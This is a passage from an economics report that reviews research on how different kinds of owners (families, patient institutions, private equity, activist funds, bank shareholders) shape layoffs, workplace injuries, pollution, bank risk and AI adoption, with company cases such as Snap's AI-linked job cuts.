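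The data covered 51,414 yearly company records from 1982 to 2015. Where institutional investors typically held their shares for 6.6 months longer, the gap was smaller by 8.9 percent of its median. If the median gap were 10 points, for example, that would be a difference of about 0.9 points.

Companies with longer-term investors were less likely to hire too many people, keep too many, or hire too few, but no less likely to dismiss too many. Patient investors therefore seem to press companies to make cuts that managers would rather avoid, without restraining companies that cut too deeply. The effect on total jobs is unclear, because some companies also hired people they would otherwise have done without.

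Whether this counts as better management depends on the owner. A family firm that keeps idle staff through a recession in return for lower wages would look inefficient by this measure, even if the arrangement made money over twenty years. Staff at a widely held company have less reason to believe a promise of security, and so less reason to accept lower pay for it. Keeping them on then mostly just costs shareholders money, including patient ones. That may be why families and long-term funds appear to have opposite effects on layoffs in a bad year, despite their similar horizons.

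Funds may also have chosen companies that already managed their workforces well. Ghaly and colleagues found similar results for index funds, which cannot freely choose their holdings, and for companies that moved between two neighbouring stock indexes. They acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence that investors monitored managers.

Other studies measure how much institutions own rather than how long they hold their shares. Kuznetsova, Gutiérrez Urtiaga and Guillamon Saorin, in *Institutional Investors and the Job Market*, estimate that a 1 percent increase in institutional ownership leads to 1.18 percent fewer job advertisements, though the result's statistical significance depends on how they calculate the margin of error. They report that Falato and colleagues (2022), using American census data on workplaces, found lower employment after larger and more concentrated institutional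 shareholders increased their stakes. A large index fund may hold shares for decades, so these results concern shareholders' power more than their horizon.

The evidence on owners with short horizons is mixed. Baker found that employment fell at companies after activist campaigns. But in the earlier version of Giannetti and Yu's study, after tariff cuts, employment growth slowed less at companies with more transient shareholders, perhaps because they kept more of their customers. Short-horizon owners may save jobs by pressing a company that is losing market share to adapt, even though pressure to cut costs can reduce employment at a company whose market is stable.

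### Jobs lost to technology

When sales recover after a recession, a company may need the workers it laid off, but it will not need those it replaced with machines. Most of the research on owners and layoffs covers recessions or does not distinguish between these two causes.

| Evidence | What it measures | Kind of job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sraer and Thesmar | Employment as industry sales rise and fall | Downturn |
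| Ellul and colleagues | Employment as industry or company sales change | Mainly downturn |
| Bassanini and colleagues | Dismissals and hiring, whatever the cause | Both, not separated |
| Børsting and Thomsen | Staff turnover and tenure | Both, not separated, and mixed with resignations |
| Ghaly and colleagues | Staff growth compared with a prediction | Both, not separated |
| Kuznetsova and colleagues | Job advertisements | Neither, because it covers only hiring |

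The investment fund mergers that Emmens and colleagues studied are closer to the second kind, because companies patented more automation technology after the mergers. However, the employment estimates were unreliable.

Firms can usually protect workers better from temporary trouble than from permanent change. Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2005), cited by Ellul and colleagues, found that Italian companies fully protected workers' earnings from temporary changes in the company's performance but only partly from permanent ones. In Ellul and colleagues' own data, the link between public benefits and family firms' protection of jobs disappeared when changes in sales were lasting. If family firms mainly protect workers during temporary downturns, their record in recessions may be a poor guide to what they will do when software takes over a department's work.

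The earlier example shows why permanent change is harder. Suppose a machine takes over a worker's tasks, so that their work no longer covers their pay. The company loses 7,000 on that worker every year instead of one year in five. If replaced workers retire or resign after five years on average, keeping each one costs 35,000. Dismissing them would destroy the trust of the remaining staff, which is worth 1,000 a year for each person.

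That trust is worth 30,000 per remaining worker to an owner who will stay thirty years, but only 5,000 to one who will stay five. The thirty-year owner therefore does better by keeping the promise unless the machine replaces nearly half the staff, while the five-year owner does better by dismissing people once it replaces more than one worker in eight. If it replaces more than half the staff, both do better by dismissing people. Either owner would find the promise more expensive to keep if a rival had already dismissed its replaced workers and cut its prices.

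By this reasoning, a patient owner would adopt the machine and let the workforce shrink as people leave, much as French family firms relied on reduced hiring. Existing staff would be safer than under a short-term owner, but the jobs would still disappear, and this would first affect young people looking for their first job.

French family firms may also have dismissed fewer people because they had replaced less work with technology. Bassanini and colleagues found that these firms used computers, the internet and internal networks much less than other companies did, and had adopted fewer new management practices. If the owners were slower to automate, they had not yet had to keep employees whose work technology had replaced, which is when a promise of job security is most expensive.

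## Accidents, pollution and bank risk under different owners

When a company injures workers or pollutes a river, or when a bank fails, much of the loss falls on other people, whereas an owner that funds a failed research project loses its own money. An AI system that wrongly refuses insurance claims or misreads hospital scans would also do most of its damage outside the company. Records of injuries, emissions and bank failures are therefore probably a better guide than research budgets to how owners would handle an unreliable technology.

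The evidence is mixed on whether long horizons make owners careful about harming others. If they did, family firms would have the best records, and activists' targets and companies owned by private equity firms would have the worst. Some of the evidence fits this pattern, but several studies found fewer injuries or less pollution under owners with short horizons.

### Injuries at companies close to a profit target

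When eBay missed a profit forecast by a cent in the last quarter of 2004, its share price fell 22 percent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether managers under pressure to meet such forecasts neglect safety.

Caskey and Ozel matched the injury reports that American workplaces filed with OSHA, the federal safety regulator, between 2002 and 2011 with the accounts of 868 parent companies. They singled out companies that met analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, because managers who strain to reach a forecast tend to land in that range. The median workplace in this group reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12 percent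 in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

Injuries in this group were more common where output per employee was higher and where the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Company accounts do not show safety spending separately, so by Stein's reasoning managers would cut it early. The gap was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to neglect safety less when injuries cost the company more.

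The study measures stock market pressure, not owners' horizons. A surge in orders could explain its result, by both lifting profit to the forecast and overworking staff. Scrutiny from analysts can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions.

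UCLA Anderson Review describes two studies that found similar effects on pollution. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that American companies released 15 percent more toxic material when their profits were close to forecasts. Liu and colleagues (2021) found that Chinese state-owned companies emitted more toxic gas when they were under pressure to report higher profits. Governments rarely sell such companies, so even a long-term owner may offer the public little protection if it judges managers by this year's profit.

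Coal mines provide a more direct test of ownership. Gilje and Wittry (2022) found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that safety worsened when American mines became owned by listed companies, mainly in mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated in mines whose previous private owners had stronger community ties, which suggests that those ties had restrained the owners.

### Safer workplaces after private equity buyouts

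Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. Critics expect private equity firms to save on maintenance and training because they typically buy a whole company with a lot of borrowed money and plan to sell it within several years.

The study matched each workplace in a bought-out company with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that had not gone through a buyout, and followed them from four years before the buyout to four years after. The bought-out workplaces had averaged 6.7 injuries a year per 100 employees. That rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 (11 to 15 percent) relative to the comparison group. The improvement appeared in the second year, which is plausible because new working routines take time to learn.

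Surprise inspections found serious violations 22 to 29 percent less often than before, relative to the comparison group, which suggests that companies were not just reporting fewer injuries. The new owners did not reduce injuries by eliminating dangerous jobs either. They cut employment by an average of about 13 percent per workplace, but the cuts were larger where injuries were already rare. Injuries fell no faster in industries with many routine tasks, which are the easiest to automate.

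Better management is a more likely explanation. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more data on daily operations and monitored managers more closely. Some buyers accepted lower profits in the first two years in the hope of higher profits in the fourth and fifth. An owner planning to sell in five years can therefore be more patient than stock market investors who react to each quarter's results.

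Consistent with that idea, injuries fell most at companies that had many analysts and high-turnover shareholders before the buyout, and did not clearly change at companies that were already private. Cohn and colleagues consider this explanation speculative, because listed and private companies differ in many other ways. Heavy debt seemed to limit the safety gains, since injuries fell less after buyouts that left companies with more debt.

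The planned sale may also have encouraged owners to take more care over safety. Companies whose injuries fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Buyers can check injury records and inspection reports before they pay. Rare defects in an automated system would be harder for them to check for, so the same owner might have less reason to look for them.

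Some companies have had very poor safety records under private equity. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), an advocacy group, reports that OSHA investigated at least four amputations and three deaths among employees of the cleaning company Packers Sanitation after Blackstone bought it in 2018. One company may not be typical, but the case is consistent with Cohn and colleagues' finding of no clear safety improvement after buyouts of companies that, like Packers, were already private.

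### Greenhouse gases, which cost companies little

Private equity's better record on injuries does not seem to extend to greenhouse gases. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) linked American emissions records for 2007 to 2016 to company accounts. It found that independent private companies emitted about a third less than listed ones, after adjusting for size, industry, state and other characteristics. Emissions from companies owned by private equity firms did not differ from those of listed companies.

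Injuries cost a company money through lost working time, higher insurance premiums and fines. In those years, most American companies paid nothing for emitting carbon dioxide. A private equity firm may therefore fix the problems that reduce its profit and leave the others alone.

The result depends heavily on the adjustments, because without them the independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than the listed ones. Many of the private energy companies were customer-owned cooperatives, so the result is weak evidence about family owners.

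Among listed companies, emissions were higher where share prices reacted more strongly to profit news, which is consistent with Caskey and Ozel's results. But poison pills and other takeover defences made no difference, so protecting managers from removal did not seem to reduce emissions. Emissions were lower where mutual funds held more of the shares.

### Family reputation and local pollution

Family firms have the best records in studies of toxic chemicals. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 listed American companies that had to report their emissions between 1998 and 2002. The 101 family firms, defined as those in which relatives owned or controlled at least 5 percent of the votes, had better environmental records than the others, particularly at the local level.

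Berrone and colleagues attribute family firms' better environmental performance to families' desire to protect their standing in the community. Luis Gomez-Mejia, one of the researchers, adds in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unsoiled Reputations* that a family becomes more visible when it has many plants in one area. *Ethical correlates of family control*, by Gomez-Mejia, Muñoz-Bullón and colleagues, also found better environmental performance among family firms in 22 European countries.

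Carbon emissions show a different pattern. In *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2024) studied the emissions that 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the United States reported for 2023 and 2024. They used AI models to search public information for signs that controlling families cared about the environment, such as donations, campaigning and green investments. Companies whose families showed weak concern emitted about 25 percent more than widely held companies, while those whose families showed strong concern emitted about the same as widely held companies.

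Where reducing emissions was probably cheap, family firms whose owners cared strongly about the environment emitted 10 to 24 percent less than widely held companies. Family firms emitted 20 to 50 percent more than widely held companies where reductions were probably expensive, whatever the family's views.

Dyck and colleagues also explain why earlier research on carbon had favored family firms. In 2010 only 18 percent of comparable companies reported their emissions, so researchers often relied on estimates for the rest. If the dirtiest family firms do not report and researchers assign them typical emissions, family firms look cleaner than they are. This objection does not apply to Berrone and colleagues, who studied companies that had to report.

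Both sets of results can be right, because neighbours can trace a smell or a contaminated stream to the family that owns the plant, but nobody can trace a hotter summer to one company. Concern for reputation might therefore make a family careful with a system that could visibly injure its customers, but do little to prevent small errors spread across millions of people.

*Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that even an owner who cares about the public may be reluctant to pay for its protection. Suppose a filter costs a company 600 and is worth 1 to each of a town's 1,000 residents. A resident who owns a thousandth of the company pays 0.60 to gain 1 and wants the filter, but one who owns half pays 300 for the same gain. By this reasoning, a controlling family should want less protection than small shareholders, unless its reputation is at stake. A foundation may be an exception, because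 none of its board members would personally keep the money it saved.

Concern for reputation can also weaken when a company needs money. The business school IESE, summarising Berrone's research, reports that family firms tend to cut their social programmes when profits fall.

### How activist campaigns reduced pollution

Activist funds reduced pollution at the companies they targeted. Akey and Appel (2020), in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, followed 1,333 American plants whose parent companies became targets in 218 campaigns between 1994 and 2015. Compared with plants whose parent companies had not been targeted, emissions of each chemical fell by about 17 percent. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people fell by about a quarter, and plants were less likely to face enforcement action for breaking environmental laws.

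Akey and Appel found no increase in measures to prevent pollution. Production fell by about 10 percent and emissions per unit of output by about 8 percent, although the second figure was uncertain. Together these declines account for the whole drop in emissions of about 17 percent (0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83), and more than half of that drop came from lower production.

Emissions fell only after campaigns with general or business strategy aims, which fits the idea that activists changed how plants operated. Akey and Appel call this a correlation because funds choose their targets, but emissions had not been falling before the campaigns began. Baker found that investment and employment dropped at activists' targets, which also suggests lower output.

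Some of the pollution may have moved to other companies. Chu and Zhao found that targets' toxic emissions fell by more than 40 percent across the whole company but only 20 percent at individual plants, according to Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green*. They suggest that companies closed or sold their dirtiest plants. If a target sells a plant and the buyer keeps it running, the target's emissions fall but the plant's neighbours are still exposed to its pollution.

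Activist hedge funds mostly produced cleaner air as a by-product, but long-term shareholders who campaign specifically about the environment get different results. In *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026), emissions fell because companies spent more on reducing pollution, with no sign that they had cut production or closed plants. Air quality near the plants improved, but the companies' financial performance worsened, so the environmental gains cost these shareholders money.

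Owners may be able to influence companies without campaigning. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares, with no sign of more shareholder proposals or votes against directors. In both cases, the owners' goals probably mattered as much as how long they planned to hold their shares.

### Banks with powerful owners

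A bank's owners can gain from a gamble that loses money on average. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which depositors supplied 95 and the owners 5, and it considers a gamble with an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 15. If the gamble fails, the owners lose only their 5, and a government insurer covers the 10 that depositors would otherwise lose.

| | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average |
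|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +10 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Deposit insurer | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Both together | +10 | −15 | −2.5 |

Managers may be less keen than owners to take risks, because they would lose their jobs and reputations if the bank failed. An owner with enough votes can overrule them.

Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, studied ownership and risk at large listed banks in 48 countries. They measured risk by how far profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, to wipe out a bank's capital. Banks with more powerful shareholders were closer to that point. Deposit insurance was associated with more risk only at banks with an owner powerful enough to take advantage of it, so the same rule can have different effects under different owners.

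The link may not hold for smaller banks, since researchers who added them to the comparison found only a weak one, and only among large banks. But between 2004 and 2008, banks whose governance favored shareholders were also closer to insolvency, especially large banks in countries with sound public finances. Governments there could best afford a rescue, which supports the explanation that owners took risks because others would bear the losses.

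A long horizon can restrain such an owner if the bank's expected future profits are large enough. If a family expects later profits worth 8 and would lose them if the bank failed, the gamble costs it 1.5 on average, so it should refuse. If the bank is doing badly and has little future profit to protect, the family gains from gambling just as a short-term owner does.

Other companies face the same temptation when they could cause more damage than they can pay for, or than a court would make them pay for. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, give the example of drug companies that marketed opioids aggressively, whose legal liability could be far less than the costs of addiction and overdose. They argue that owners who find it expensive to monitor managers rely more on performance pay, which encourages managers to expand harmful production.

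### Data breaches and other technology failures

Direct evidence on technology failures is thin. *Organizational Aspects of Cyber Security in Family Firms*, a study of 184 German companies, reports that family businesses recognise cyber security as important but do too little to organise for it. In a Deloitte survey described by Spear's, 36 percent of family businesses regularly assessed their security. The consultancy Kroll surveyed 325 leaders responsible for private equity firms' companies, and 80 percent reported disruption from cyber risk in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber risk is becoming a hold-period problem for private equity firms*. Without matching figures for other companies, the two surveys cannot show whether either kind of owner is more careless.

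*From Shares to Shields* links ownership to actual breaches, but the owners are employees who hold shares through a company plan. Among companies with the same value of shares per employee, protection against breaches varied with how the shares were distributed among staff. After the first prominent breach in an industry, companies with such plans increased the number of employee owners by 7 to 10 percent. The result may not apply to families or funds, because employees can prevent some breaches themselves by handling passwords and suspicious emails carefully, which a distant shareholder cannot do.

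Liability could also discourage owners from getting involved. In the National Law Review, lawyers advise private equity firms to think carefully before directing the operations of a company they have bought, because doing so could make them liable for its data breaches. An owner that follows this advice might leave security to the company's managers, although closer monitoring by owners seems to have helped make workplaces safer after buyouts.

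## Surveys and firm data on AI adoption by type of owner

Research budgets, dismissals and accident records show how different owners handled earlier risks. A few recent studies directly examine whether a company's owners affect its use of AI. Most cover only family firms, and many of the figures come from consultancies.

### Family owners and family managers in Germany

In *AI Adoption in Family Firms*, Soluk, Miroshnychenko and Nambisan (2026) built a theory from 125 interviews at eight German companies, then tested it on survey data from 1,444 German firms. They distinguish passive family ownership, in which the family owns the business but does not run it, from active family management, in which family members hold executive posts.

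Soluk and colleagues found that companies with stronger ties to suppliers, customers and competitors adopted more AI. A trusted supplier can help a company test a system that its own staff do not understand. Supplier ties raised adoption less under passive family ownership and more under active family management. Their interviews suggested that family involvement matters more widely, but their survey supported these opposing effects only for supplier ties.

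In an invented example, three companies without strong supplier ties might each have a 10 percent chance of using AI. Strong ties might raise that chance to 20 percent at a typical company, 15 percent at one with a passive family owner, and 25 percent at one run by family members. The finding therefore concerns how much supplier ties increase AI use, and does not establish that companies with passive family owners use less AI overall.

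Columbia Business School's *Is AI a Threat to Legacy* (2026) describes why owners outside management might hesitate to adopt AI. They may fear losing control as decisions pass from people to systems, or revealing sensitive knowledge when the company shares data with partners. Relatives who run the company are closer to its operations and can decide faster. Families that run their company and families that only own it may both plan to keep it for generations, so a long horizon alone cannot explain why they differ. Relatives interested in technology may also be more likely to become executives, which may explain part of the difference.

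Installing a supplier's system requires different skills from inventing something new, and a family manager could be good at one and poor at the other. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with Block's finding that companies managed by family members receive fewer patent citations.

When the German survey took place, before the current wave of generative AI, companies were more likely to need a supplier's help to start using AI. Employees can now start with a free chatbot, so supplier ties may matter less for starting and more for building AI into a company's main operations.

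### What surveys of family businesses count

Deloitte's *Family business technology transformation 2026* (2026) found that 86 percent of the family businesses surveyed use AI. The survey covered 1,587 businesses (InvestmentNews, *Families businesses race to embrace AI, but digital gaps threaten long-term competitiveness*, 2026). They came from 35 countries, and all had revenue of at least $100 million (Family Wealth Report, *AI Not Experimental Any More*).

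The 86 percent combines 44 percent that actively use AI in several areas with 42 percent that use it selectively. Deloitte nevertheless calls AI "robust and enterprise-wide" in these companies, while describing their use of technology in general as often "partial". The survey's other headline, that about half think they invest too little in operational technology, combines 11 percent that called their investment insufficient with 37 percent that called it moderate.

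KPMG, another consultancy, also found 86 percent in its 2026 survey of American family businesses, but its figure includes companies that are only piloting AI. The survey had 109 responses, according to TechInformed, so even if the sample were random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 80 to 93 percent.

Neither survey can show whether family ownership affects AI adoption, because neither compares family firms with other companies. If 95 percent of similar non-family companies used AI, family firms would be behind, and if 75 percent did, they would be ahead. Deloitte's large sample of family businesses does not solve this problem.

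Academic studies also often cover only family firms, so they can't compare AI adoption across types of owner. *From Intelligence to Creativity* (2025) found that AI raised innovation spending at listed Chinese family firms, but it included no other firms and studied AI's effects rather than which companies adopt it. *Digital Capabilities, Family Involvement, and Competitive Performance* (2026) surveyed 160 Tunisian family firms, all of which had already adopted AI.

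Among Chinese family firms between 2010 and 2022, *Family Firm Origin and AI Orientation* (2026) found a stronger orientation towards AI in entrepreneurial firms than in restructured ones. The difference was smaller where the family had been in control for longer, and larger where competition was more intense. Long control in the past is not the same as a long horizon, but the result gives reason not to assume that families who stay for decades will be the first to adopt AI.

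Consultancies also have an interest in the answer, because they sell technology advice to the companies they survey. A bigger problem may be that companies that use AI are more likely to answer a survey about technology. If half of all family businesses use AI, and 30 percent of users reply but only 10 percent of non-users do, then 75 percent of the replies will come from users.

### Comparison with official figures

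The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks companies of every kind about AI. ONS (2025) found that 9 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2023. By June 2026, a different ONS survey found that the share was about 35 percent, and 49 percent among businesses with 250 or more employees. Deloitte's companies are closest in size to those larger businesses. For example, a company with $100 million in revenue would have about 330 staff at $300,000 of revenue per employee.

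| Respondents | What counted as using AI | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK businesses with 10 or more employees, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% | ONS |
| UK businesses with 250 or more employees, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 49% | ONS |
| Senior executives of UK firms, separate academic survey | At least one AI technology | 71% | ONS |
| Family businesses with revenue of at least $100 million, 2026 | Any use, including selective use | 86% | Deloitte |
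| 109 US family businesses, 2026 | Piloting AI or using it at scale | 86% | TechInformed |
| Family businesses, PwC figures from 2024 | Implemented anywhere in operations | 7% | FFI Practitioner's *AI Adoption in Family Enterprises* |

Deloitte's figure for family firms is 37 points above the official one for large British businesses, but differences in method could produce most of that gap. Even within Britain, the executives' figure is 36 points above the official one for businesses with 10 or more employees. ONS explains that executives take a broad view of whether AI is in use anywhere in the firm, while lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular departments. The mix of company sizes also matters.

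The PwC figure would suggest the opposite, that family firms lag badly. FFI Practitioner compares the 7 percent with 32 percent for all companies, and reports that 49 percent of family businesses had banned AI or not begun exploring it. The comparison is informative only if both groups were similar in size and answered the same question. Adoption is also changing quickly, so surveys taken a year or two apart are hard to compare. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) report in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* that adoption among large British firms rose from less than 20 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2025.

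All these figures record whether a company uses AI, but they are weak evidence of how much the company depends on it. In the June 2026 ONS survey, only 10 percent of AI-using businesses with at least 10 employees said they used it extensively.

### Foreign owners and the part that management plays

A stronger design compares different owners within one survey. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, linked British firms' answers about management in 2020 to their use of AI in 2023. Among 1,292 firms, foreign-owned ones were 2.5 percentage points less likely to use AI than domestic ones of similar size, age, industry, region, productivity and management, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

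Simpler comparisons show higher adoption among foreign-owned businesses. In a UK government survey, 68 percent of overseas-owned businesses were adopting new technology, compared with 44 percent of those with no overseas owner or activity. The survey covers many technologies, including remote working systems, and the comparison does not adjust for size, even though foreign-owned businesses are often large and large businesses adopt more.

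However, the adjustments in Coyle and colleagues' study may hide some of the owners' influence on AI adoption. Firms with more structured management were more likely to use AI, and an increase of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 management score was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in that likelihood. If foreign owners improve management, and better management leads to AI adoption, comparing firms with equal management scores removes that effect.

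The practices most closely linked to AI adoption were tracking performance indicators and setting targets. Cohn and colleagues reported that private equity firms collected more operating data and monitored managers more closely after buyouts, so their companies might adopt AI sooner. French family firms had adopted fewer new management practices than other companies, which suggests they would adopt AI later. Both are inferences from studies of other questions.

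Coyle and colleagues also left out firms that thought AI did not apply to their business, which were half of those that answered the technology questions. This makes sense for a study of management, but it could hide an effect of ownership. If family owners dismissed AI as irrelevant more often than other owners, those firms would be missing from the comparison instead of counting as late adopters. The researchers list family management as a variable but report no result for it.

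In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Management of Family Firms*, Dick, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed family and non-family firms in neighbouring regions of Austria and the Czech Republic to compare them directly on AI in financial management. Their abstract for a June 2026 conference gives no results.

### Private equity and venture capital

Accordion's *AI is changing finance. Private equity is behind* (2026) reports that 77 percent of companies backed by venture capital had adopted AI, compared with 59 percent of those backed by private equity. Both kinds of owner normally plan to sell their stakes within a limited number of years, but venture capital funds mostly back young companies, often in technology, while private equity firms tend to buy established ones. The 18-point gap therefore suggests that the type of company matters a great deal, whatever the owner's horizon.

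Accordion, a consultancy that works with private equity firms, combined a survey of 400 private equity investors and finance chiefs with payment records from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Accordion benefits if private equity firms feel they are falling behind on AI. Payment records avoid exaggeration by executives, but they exclude companies that don't use Ramp and miss free tools, which the ONS found to be the most common form of AI in several British industries.

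Accordion also reports that 98 percent of private equity investors call AI a priority, but stated intentions are weak evidence of adoption. In ONS data, 38 percent of British firms that had planned to adopt AI in 2024 reported doing so, compared with 27 percent of firms that had not planned to.

Evidence on spending is more favorable to private equity. The investment firm Future Standard cites academic research in which companies raised IT spending by an average of 21 percent in the two years after a buyout, relative to comparable companies without private equity owners. The increase was larger in industries more exposed to AI and at companies that had spent little on technology before. The research covers all IT spending, not only AI, but it at least compares similar companies under different owners. It does not contradict Accordion's figures, since a manufacturer can spend more than its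 rivals after a buyout and still use less AI than a software start-up.

### Using AI to monitor or to innovate

Owners might also influence what a company uses AI for. Elaine Pak, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, plans to test this in *Ownership, Corporate Ambidexterity, and AI Adoption*. The project compares short-horizon owners, such as private equity and hedge funds, with long-term ones, such as the dedicated institutional investors in Bushee's classification, to see whether their companies use AI to monitor and improve what they already do or to develop something new.

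Pak argues that owners who insist on strict performance measures may lead companies into an "exploitation trap", in which AI makes existing work more efficient but displaces the exploration that long-term success requires. For instance, a warehouse company might use AI to time its pickers and never try a different warehouse design. The project's abstract presents this as an argument to test and reports no findings.

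Earlier evidence is mixed. Drug makers turned from novel compounds to imitations after activist campaigns, which resembles the trap. But Brav and colleagues found that patenting rose at the companies activists targeted. Coyle and colleagues suggest that firms with strong performance tracking may want AI partly to monitor their workers. If so, close management and AI could be linked under any type of owner.

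Pak's short-horizon group includes both private equity firms, which can usually order a company to adopt a new system, and hedge funds, which can only press for one. If companies in Pak's two groups used AI differently, the owners' control might explain the difference better than their horizon.

### Safeguards

There is even less evidence on testing and oversight. TechInformed reports that 40 percent of family businesses in the KPMG survey had a formal framework for governing AI. Since 86 percent were piloting or using AI, at least 46 percent were doing so without a framework. This is less concerning if many of them were running small pilots. Family firms also tend to have fewer formal procedures of any kind, so some may check AI systems carefully without a written policy, and some that have a policy may not follow it.

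The consultancy Grant Thornton (2026) says companies owned by private equity firms lack governance when they introduce AI, but it doesn't compare them with companies under other owners. It also argues that eventual buyers will demand evidence of what AI has achieved. If buyers also asked for test results and error records, owners planning a sale would have a reason to keep them, much as the prospect of a sale may have encouraged safer workplaces.

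Oliver Wyman's *The private equity agenda in the age of AI* compares types of owner, but on risk in general rather than technology risk. In its survey of chief executives, 38 percent at public companies and 29 percent at private equity-owned companies said their boards had become more involved in risk, compliance and crisis management. Only 51 respondents ran private equity-owned companies, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The question was also about recent increases, which chief executives would have had less reason to report if their boards were already closely involved.

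None of these surveys separates out foundation-owned, dual-class or state-owned companies, or the targets of activist funds. They also don't show whether companies with some types of owner cut staff sooner after adopting AI than others. In the June 2026 ONS survey, about 6 percent of businesses using AI to improve their operations said it had reduced their headcount. At that rate, a survey the size of KPMG's would include only about six companies reporting a reduction, too few to compare types of owner.

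The British survey that Coyle and colleagues used asked whether firms had tested AI without putting it into use, and 9.2 percent had, slightly more than the 8.6 percent that were using it. Comparing these shares by type of owner would show which owners' companies were still at the trial stage, although some firms may have tested AI and then abandoned it.

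## Company cases of AI adoption and job cuts

Since 2025, foundation-owned companies, dual-class firms and the targets of activist funds have all made large public decisions about AI, jobs or both. A single case can show that a certain kind of owner is capable of a decision, and in what order events happened, but not what the company would have done under a different owner. The best-known cases are probably extreme, because dismissing thousands of people in a day is more likely to make news than shrinking slowly over ten years.

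### Activist funds that want AI sooner

Starboard Value, an activist fund with about 9 percent of the travel review company Tripadvisor, began pressing the company to change in mid-2025. In February 2026 it called the pace of change "unacceptable in an environment where speed matters", according to Dixon, Ryan and colleagues in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*. Starboard feared that travellers would plan trips with other companies' AI tools. Roughneen (2026) reports in *AI lights up new avenues for activists while reviving classic themes* that Starboard also criticised Tripadvisor for being "massively late and incredibly slow" to launch an AI version of its service.

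Starboard could credibly threaten to replace the board because other shareholders were already unhappy. The chair had faced 70 percent opposition at the 2025 annual meeting. In March 2026 Tripadvisor settled by agreeing to add four directors. Giblin's *Wildest Campaigns of 2026* describes the campaign as one of the first to centre on AI. The settlement gave Starboard more influence over how soon Tripadvisor adopts AI. It is weak evidence of what the company then did, because new directors can ask for either a quick launch or a longer trial.

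Some activist campaigns about AI have little to do with adopting it. Elliott Management urged the London Stock Exchange Group to explain its AI strategy better, apparently because Elliott thought investors were exaggerating the threat from AI. Palliser Capital wants the Japanese food group Ajinomoto to charge more for an insulating film that chipmakers need for AI processors. Dixon and colleagues, who work for the communications firm Edelman Smithfield, expect funds that do demand adoption to worry less than managers about staff, regulators and reputation. They offer no measurements, and their firm has an interest in companies taking activists seriously, but the prediction fits what happened at Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat.

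Irenic Capital Management held about 2.5 percent of Snap's non-voting Class A shares. The co-founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, have nearly all the votes, so Irenic could not win a proxy contest. On 31 March 2026 it published a letter arguing that "AI can and should replace many existing roles" and recommending that Snap eliminate about 1,000 of them. On 15 April, Spiegel (2026) told staff in *Organizational Changes at Snap* that about 1,000 people would leave, including 16 percent of full-time employees, and that Snap would close more than 300 vacancies.

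Spiegel wrote that the cuts would save more than $500 million a year and bring the company closer to a profit, and that AI let teams "reduce repetitive work". Irenic had also demanded that Snap close or spin off Spectacles, its augmented-reality glasses, which Irenic estimated had cost more than $3.5 billion and were still costing $500 million a year. It wanted every share to carry one vote, too. Spiegel announced neither step in the memo.

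The founders thus kept their control and, at least for now, a project that may take years to pay off. In Chemmanur and Jiao's theory, extra votes exist to protect such projects. But founders with long horizons can still be quick to cut jobs. Here, protecting a slow project may have made the cuts more necessary, because the expected savings were about as large as the yearly cost of the glasses.

Irenic may have made Snap's cut larger or earlier, or it may have recommended something it expected Snap to do anyway. Irenic's number matched Snap's, and The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) concludes that the fund's cost-cutting argument "found a receptive audience". But two weeks is a short time to plan a cut of that size, and Spiegel wrote that the review had taken several months. He had described Snap as facing a "crucible moment" the previous autumn.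 Snap had also cut 20 percent of its staff in 2022 and 10 percent in 2024, long before Irenic's public campaign.

Snap made a profit of $56 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $104 million a year earlier (Telecompaper, *Snap moves to net profit in Q3*). If the full savings had arrived by then, they would be worth about $125 million a quarter, or most of that $160 million improvement. However, daily user growth had stalled in nearly every market (Hutchinson, 2026, *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3*). Snap's shares fell by almost 10 percent after the results, and analysts cut their price target to $5 (Fóri, 2026, *Snap-Aktie*). Irenic had said its plan could lift the price above $26.

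### A founder cuts four jobs in ten

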